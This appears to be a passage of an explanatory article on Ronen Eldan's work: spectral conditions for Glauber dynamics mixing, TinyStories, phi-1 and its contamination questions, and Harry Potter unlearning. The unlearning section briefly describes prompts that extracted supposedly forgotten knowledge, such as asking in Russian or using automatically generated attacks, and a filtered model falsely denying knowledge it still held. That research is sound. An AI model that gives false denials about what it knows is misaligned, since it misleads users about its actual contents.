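A positive entry $J_{ij}$ of the interaction matrix makes spins $i$ and $j$ more likely to agree, and a negative one makes them more likely to differ. The external field $h$ pushes individual spins up or down. Calculating the probabilities exactly generally requires summing over all $2^n$ configurations, so researchers usually draw samples with Glauber dynamics. Each step picks a spin $i$ at random and redraws it given the others, setting it to +1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-2m_i})$, where $m_i=h_i+\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}x_j$. The procedure has mixed once its distribution is close to $p$ from any starting point, which can take exponentially long if there are bottlenecks.

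Roland Dobrushin's classical condition guarantees fast mixing when the absolute values of the entries in each row of $J$ add up to less than 1. This is far too strict for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model, in which the interactions are independent Gaussians with variance $\beta^2/n$ and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. With 10,000 spins, the condition holds only for $\beta$ below about 0.0125, whereas physicists expected fast mixing for all $\beta<1$.

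Eldan, Koehler and Zeitouni (2020), in *A Spectral Condition for Spectral Gap*, which appeared in a journal in 2022, replaced row sums with eigenvalues. If all eigenvalues of $J$ are at least 0 and the largest, $\|J\|$, is below 1, then every function $\varphi$ of the spins satisfies

$$(1-\|J\|)\operatorname{Var}(\varphi)\le\mathcal{E}(\varphi,\varphi).$$

This is a Poincaré inequality like the one in the KLS conjecture, but with the squared gradient replaced by $\mathcal E$, which sums, over all spins, the average variance of $\varphi$ when that spin is redrawn. The inequality implies mixing in about $n^2$ steps unless the external field is very strong. Since $x_i^2=1$, adding the same number to every diagonal entry of $J$ does not change the model, so the inequality holds whenever the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $J$ differ by less than 1. In the SK model they differ by about $4\beta$,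 which gives fast mixing for $\beta<1/4$. Roland Bauerschmidt and Thierry Bodineau had already proved a similar inequality in this range, but with a different notion of gradient that does not yield a polynomial mixing time for Glauber dynamics.

Stochastic localization enters through the quadratic factor that builds up as the process runs. In an Ising model this factor simply reduces the interaction matrix, from $J$ to $J-B_t$, while the random linear factors change only the external field. Every stage of the process is therefore still an Ising model. Eldan and his coauthors stopped the process when the remaining matrix had rank one, so that $J_{ij}=u_iu_j$ for a single vector $u$. An older theorem of Liming Wu covers that case. To carry the inequality back to the original model, they steered the process in directions that barely change the average of $\varphi$, which preserves its variance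 on average. This steering requires at least two available directions, which is why they stopped at rank one. They also proved that $\mathcal E$ can only decrease on average. Writing $\nu_0$ for the original model and $\nu_T$ for the random final one, the argument is

$$(1-\|J\|)\operatorname{Var}_{\nu_0}(\varphi)\approx(1-\|J\|)\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{Var}_{\nu_T}(\varphi)\le\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{E}_{\nu_T}(\varphi,\varphi)\le\mathcal{E}_{\nu_0}(\varphi,\varphi).$$

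### From β < 1/4 to β < 1

The limit of 1 on the largest eigenvalue can't be raised for all matrices, because in the Curie–Weiss model, where all spins attract one another equally, mixing becomes slow as soon as that eigenvalue exceeds 1. Further progress on the SK model therefore had to use more information about its matrix. In 2022 Yuansi Chen and Eldan developed localization schemes, a general framework for gradually turning a distribution into easier ones and carrying mixing bounds back to the original. By 2024 other researchers had used stochastic localization to reach $\beta\approx0.295$. *Randomstrasse101* (2025), a list of open problems, still included the SK model.

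Most of the remaining progress came in 2026. In May, *Potential Hessian Ascent III* (Davies, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached $\beta<1/2$ with a different sampler, which simulates stochastic localization itself. In August, *Optimal Mixing of Glauber Dynamics for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model at $\beta<1/2$* (Wang, 2026) proved that Glauber dynamics mixes in about $n\log n$ steps in the same range, the best possible order. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra generated the main ideas for Wang's Poincaré inequality, and he used Chen and Eldan's framework to derive the optimal mixing time from that inequality. In September, *Rank-1-perturbed trickledown theorems* (2026) extended fast mixing slightly beyond 1/2.

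OpenAI then proved a Poincaré inequality for Glauber dynamics at every $\beta<1$ in a preprint. The reference list of *Rapid mixing of Potts Glauber dynamics throughout uniqueness* (2026) gives the preprint's date as 24 September and includes no individual authors, so the entry is not evidence that Eldan took part. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Sampling from the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model up to Criticality* that the proof uses stochastic localization to get an inequality with a tiny error term, and then removes the error.

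Du and colleagues also used localization schemes to prove that simulated annealing, which runs Glauber dynamics while slowly raising $\beta$ from zero, samples accurately for all $\beta<1$. They had worked on the problem since early 2025. When they gave GPT-6 Astra Pro their earlier documents and a proof strategy, it produced a complete 85-page proof. They then simplified the proof over several weeks with more help from AI.

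*Exponentially Slow Mixing of the Low Temperature SK Model* (2025) showed that Glauber dynamics can take exponential time to mix at low temperature (large $\beta$). In *Mixing of Glauber Dynamics on High Overlap Gibbs Measures*, Bandeira, El Alaoui and Rödder (2026) used stochastic localization to prove that a strong external field can restore fast mixing. *Edge-Tilting Field Dynamics* (2026) describes a case that existing localization schemes can't handle.

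### What a model builder can use

A lower bound like the one for two-layer networks can keep people from searching for a network that doesn't exist. If a task requires a function like $g$, no training method will make a two-layer network of moderate width succeed. But people who build networks rarely know which function they need. For example, there is no known formula for the distribution of English text, so nobody can check whether predicting it requires a function like $g$.

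When the conditions of an upper bound on mixing time fail, the dynamics may still mix quickly. In the SK model at $\beta=0.4$, the eigenvalues spread over about 1.6, well above the limit of 1 in the 2020 theorem, yet Wang proved that Glauber dynamics mixes quickly there. The 2020 theorem still has a practical advantage over the results for all $\beta<1$, because someone with a particular matrix can compute its eigenvalues and know before running the sampler whether the guarantee applies. Du and colleagues note that their own proof depends much more on the randomness of the matrix and gives no efficient test of this kind.

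None of Eldan's theorems provides such a test for a language model. To learn how depth and width affect language models, he later had to train small models that varied in both and compare the text they generated.

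## Experiments and case reports on language models

In 2023 Eldan told The Cognitive Revolution why he worked on small models, but said less about why he had left mathematics. He found it easy to think of ways to improve language models, but testing them on large models took a great deal of computing power. Small models trained on ordinary text wrote nothing coherent, so he could learn little from them. "I got very frustrated very quickly," he said. He called large language models "kind of a mathematical miracle", because a fairly simple training procedure produces a network that writes new text instead of only repeating what it has memorized. He hoped that a small example of the same effect would help develop the mathematics needed to explain it.

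Eldan first planned to train small models on a class of math problems. According to Quanta Magazine, he changed his mind after reading a story to his five-year-old daughter. A children's story requires grammar, some facts and a memory for characters, but only a small vocabulary.

### TinyStories

Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write roughly two million short stories. The main difficulty was making the stories varied. When Eldan asked only for a story, about a fifth of the results were about children being scared of the slide at the park. He therefore built each request around a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words that a small child would know, and often added a feature such as a dialogue or a bad ending. Given the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and asked for a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until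 the roof falls in during a thunderstorm. If the list had equal numbers of verbs, nouns and adjectives, it would allow 125 million combinations, or about 60 for every story.

Most of the models had between one and 35 million parameters and between one and eight layers, and each took at most 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor (GPU). To test a model, Eldan and Li gave it the beginnings of about 50 new stories, often cut off in the middle of a sentence, and generated ten endings for each. GPT-4 first wrote a short assessment of each ending, as a teacher might, and then graded its grammar, creativity and consistency with the beginning out of ten. In one story, a mean-looking man wants to take a girl's cat. Single endings received these grades:

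| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters, 8 layers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 million, 8 layers | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 8.3 million, 8 layers | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 28 million, 8 layers | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 21 million, 1 layer | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 33 million, 2 layers | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The smallest model kept repeating one sentence. GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced a repetitive exchange in which the man threatens the girl first with court and finally with the crematorium. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that this comparison was not very surprising, since GPT-2 had learned from very different text and had not specialized in children's stories.

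Across the TinyStories models, good grammar appeared first, then consistency, then creativity. Eldan's explanation is that training rewards a model equally for every word it predicts. Grammar helps predict a large share of words, but he estimated that only one word in 20 or 30 on a typical web page requires reasoning. A small model trained on the web therefore uses its capacity for grammar and common facts. Children's stories contain few facts, which leaves more capacity for consistency.

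The experiments also varied depth (the number of layers) and width (how many numbers represent each word inside the network). Knowledge of facts seemed to depend more on width, and keeping track of a story more on depth. The one-layer model got some factual prompts right but none that required tracking context. A narrow eight-layer model with a million parameters failed every factual prompt but sometimes stayed consistent.

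Eldan's suggested explanation is that a fact such as the capital of France needs only a single lookup, and a wider layer can store more facts. But suppose that a girl wants a cat or a dog and her mother refuses the dog. To predict "cat", the network first has to connect the refusal with "dog" and then remove "dog" from the two options. Information moves between words once per layer, so this is easier with two layers. Li added that one very wide layer can do both steps at once by storing all the combinations, but then it needs about $N^2$ entries instead of $N$. This explanation is a conjecture about trained models, unlike Eldan's depth theorem, which is about what a network can represent.

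The evidence for the pattern is thin, and Eldan and Li call it "only suggestive". They tested only a few prompts of each kind, and individual answers were erratic. For example, the 8.3-million-parameter model correctly answered that people in France speak French, while the 28-million-parameter model answered English. In another test, adding a second layer to a one-layer model raised its average consistency grade from 7.02 to 8.16 and its grammar grade from 7.45 to 8.25. This fits the idea that depth matters more for consistency, but the second layer also made the model larger.

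GPT-4 was not always a reliable grader. In one story, a girl called Lucy is stuck on a wall after her ladder falls. The one-layer model wrote that Lucy "quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy", and GPT-4 gave this continuation seven out of ten for consistency. Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that he would have liked a comparison with human graders, since GPT-4 might give higher scores to models trained on its own stories. He thought this would matter less when comparing models trained on similar stories, which was the main purpose of the experiment.

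Eldan and Li also checked whether the models were copying their training data. Most of the four- and five-word sequences in the generated stories never occurred in that data, but Eldan and Li could not rule out that the models reused plots with new details. They also found that some parts of the small models had recognizable functions. One unit in the million-parameter model responded most strongly when a story introduced its main character. Two units they examined in GPT-2 XL had no apparent function, although two is a very small sample from a large network.

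Eldan said that one of the most relevant questions the work raised was whether such results carry over to large models. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University compared the problem to research on mice, which are good models of human vision but perhaps not of human depression.

### Synthetic textbooks and phi-1

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, soon proved useful beyond children's stories. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), whose 19 authors include Bubeck, Li and Eldan, presented phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs. The researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples of public code for educational value. They trained a classifier on these ratings and used it to select about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code. They also used GPT-3.5 to generate less than a billion tokens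 of textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

HumanEval, the main test, consists of 164 short programming problems. phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of them on the first attempt, compared with 33.6 percent for StarCoder, a model 12 times its size, and 47 percent for GPT-3.5, which generated the textbooks used to train phi-1. Among smaller models, all with 350 million parameters, one trained on unfiltered code solved about 12 percent. Filtering the code raised this to 18 percent, adding the textbooks raised it to 20 percent, and adding the exercises raised it to 45 percent.

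The exercises made by far the largest difference, and they had the same format as the test. This raised the suspicion of contamination, meaning that test problems or close variants of them were in the training data. Gunasekar and colleagues anticipated the objection. A search for shared sequences of 13 words found only four matches, all of them false alarms. They then used a broader measure of similarity, removed about 40 percent of the exercises and retrained the model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with StarCoder using a more favorable prompt than before:

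| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 with a close match in the exercises | 59.5 | 52.6 | 45.7 |
| 48 without one | 29.2 | 27.1 | 31.2 |
| All 164 | 50.6 | 45.1 | 41.5 |

The retrained model still beat StarCoder overall, so copying close matches can't explain the whole advantage. But on the 48 problems without a close match, StarCoder did slightly better than both versions of phi-1. Phi-1 seems to have learned from the exercises how to solve common types of problems, without becoming better than StarCoder at less familiar ones.

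A separate team wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's score as "significantly higher" than StarCoder's, but the scores were 52 and 51 percent.

Later work gave more reason for caution about phi-1's scores. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that searching for shared word sequences often misses reworded test questions. Training on such questions raised one coding model's HumanEval score from 32.9 to 67.7 percent, though this does not show that phi-1's score was inflated in the same way. *LNE-Blocking* (2025) used an indirect method to estimate what models would score without contamination. Its estimate for phi-1 was well below the published score, and it calls overfitting "a plausible concern". Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Microsoft kept secret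 some details of how it generated the data.

Later Phi models used the same approach. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, whose training data added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on science, daily life and other general knowledge, generated from 20,000 chosen topics. For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues filtered the training data against 20 benchmarks, including HumanEval. They again looked for shared word sequences, so the filter could have missed reworded questions.

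When Eldan announced TinyStories, he asked in a thread quoted by the AI podcast Latent Space whether future models would learn almost entirely from synthetic data. Researchers are still working on how best to use synthetic data, and *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that synthetic textbooks work better when organized as whole books.

### Making a model forget Harry Potter

Language models learn from text, some of it copyrighted or private. Removing a text's influence completely would mean retraining the model without it, which is very expensive. Approximate unlearning changes the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the text, but doesn't guarantee that the text's influence is gone. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Mark Russinovich, who worked at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, tried this with the Harry Potter books and the seven-billion-parameter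 version of Meta's Llama 2.

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to find out which word a model not trained on the books would predict, and then train Llama to predict that word. An obvious alternative is to penalize the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, but most of those predictions depend on ordinary English. Penalizing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mainly damage the model's ability to handle the phrase "my name is".

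To estimate it, they first trained a copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced" model is even more inclined to continue a text with Harry Potter material. A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. Words whose scores rise in the reinforced model probably have something to do with the books, so the formula lowers them:

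$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\max(0,\;v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}).$$

Eldan and Russinovich used $\alpha=5$. Take the sentence "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", with three candidates for the next word and made-up scores:

| Next word | Baseline | Reinforced | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 11 | 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Hermione | 9.5 | 10.3 | 9.5 − 5 × 0.8 = 5.5 |
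| his | 8 | 7.6 | 8 − 5 × 0 = 8 |

The highest-scoring word is now "his". If these were the only three words, its probability would rise from 8 to 88 percent. But the formula can fail. If the reinforced model has learned that "Hermione" comes next in the book, it may raise that word's score to 11 and lower the score of "Ron" to 9.8. The formula then reduces "Hermione" to 2 but leaves "Ron" at 10, so "Ron" has the highest score.

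The second part of the method deals with such cases. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to compile a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms with ordinary replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". They ran the original model on the text with these replacements and used its scores as the baseline in the formula. Then they trained the model to make the resulting predictions when given the original text. They had to keep the model from learning to write sentences like "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'".

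The final training took about one GPU-hour, compared with the more than 184,000 used to train Llama originally. The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model answered that he was a British actor, writer and director. The dictionary method alone could reach the same familiarity score, but it lowered the general benchmark scores more. GPT-4 did not accurately judge whether answers revealed knowledge of the books, so Eldan and Russinovich inspected the final answers by hand.

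They also reported leaks, in which the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and showed knowledge of the wizarding insult "Mudblood". They warned that cleverer prompts might reveal more, and released the model so that others could look for further leaks. They expected non-fiction to be harder to unlearn, because it has fewer distinctive names and its ideas are not tied to particular words.

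Other researchers soon found more problems with the method. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) concluded that removing Harry Potter was harder than reported. For *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), researchers asked the model in Russian who Harry Potter was, and it replied that he was a character in J.K. Rowling's novels. In tests for *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), one of the model's answers was that Rowling had not written the series, and another was that no such series existed. So the method sometimes replaced knowledge with false statements, which the general benchmarks were not designed to detect.

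A model's behavior alone is also weak evidence that it has forgotten something. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested prompts and filters on the same task, without retraining the model. When asked about Hermione's time-travel device, one model generated the answer that it had never heard of such a thing, although its parameters still contained everything it had learned about the books.

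The problem was still unsolved in 2025, when *Harry Potter is Still Here!* used automatically generated prompts to attack Eldan and Russinovich's method and three others, and found that knowledge still leaked. The paper uses a strict standard, counting a single correct reference to the books as a leak. Such leaks may not matter much to a publisher who mainly wants to stop a model from reproducing long passages, but even one correct answer can be too many when the information is private or dangerous. In those cases, approximate unlearning is not a safe substitute for leaving the text out of the training data.

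### Case reports on GPT-4 and GPT-5

Eldan also co-wrote two collections of examples, both led by Bubeck. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) describes early experiments with GPT-4 and argues for testing models with more than fixed benchmarks. Li, a co-author, compared the approach to psychology. Researchers talk to the model and gradually learn what it does well and where it typically fails.

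One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something, but selected examples don't show how often it succeeds, how many attempts failed, or how much the result depended on the person who wrote the prompts.

A mathematical proof is correct or not regardless of how many attempts came before it, so *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) is strongest in mathematics. In it, Bubeck and colleagues present four new mathematical results that the human authors carefully checked, along with cases from physics, biology and other sciences. The mathematical results are more trustworthy than any impression the paper gives of how often GPT-5 helps, especially since half of its 14 authors had an OpenAI affiliation. The table of contents credits none of the case studies to Eldan, so his contribution is unclear. ChatGPT has since found most of the ideas in a proof of the KLS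 conjecture, which is stronger evidence of what AI can do in mathematics.

### Public statements about AI

Eldan's clearest public comments on AI safety come from the 2023 interview. He thought researchers were "still light years away" from understanding what happens inside large models, and doubted they would learn enough to control the models that way. But he was "very optimistic" that they could align models, or make them behave as people want. He compared this to horseback riding, since people have long relied on horses without knowing what each neuron in a horse's brain does.

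The comparison shows that people can rely on something without understanding its parts. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, because people had many generations to get to know horses, whose abilities changed little, while AI companies keep releasing more capable models.

Eldan was still at Microsoft when he said this, and he may have changed his mind since. No later public statement by him about AI risk or the future of mathematics is known. The views of OpenAI or his coauthors are not evidence of his own.
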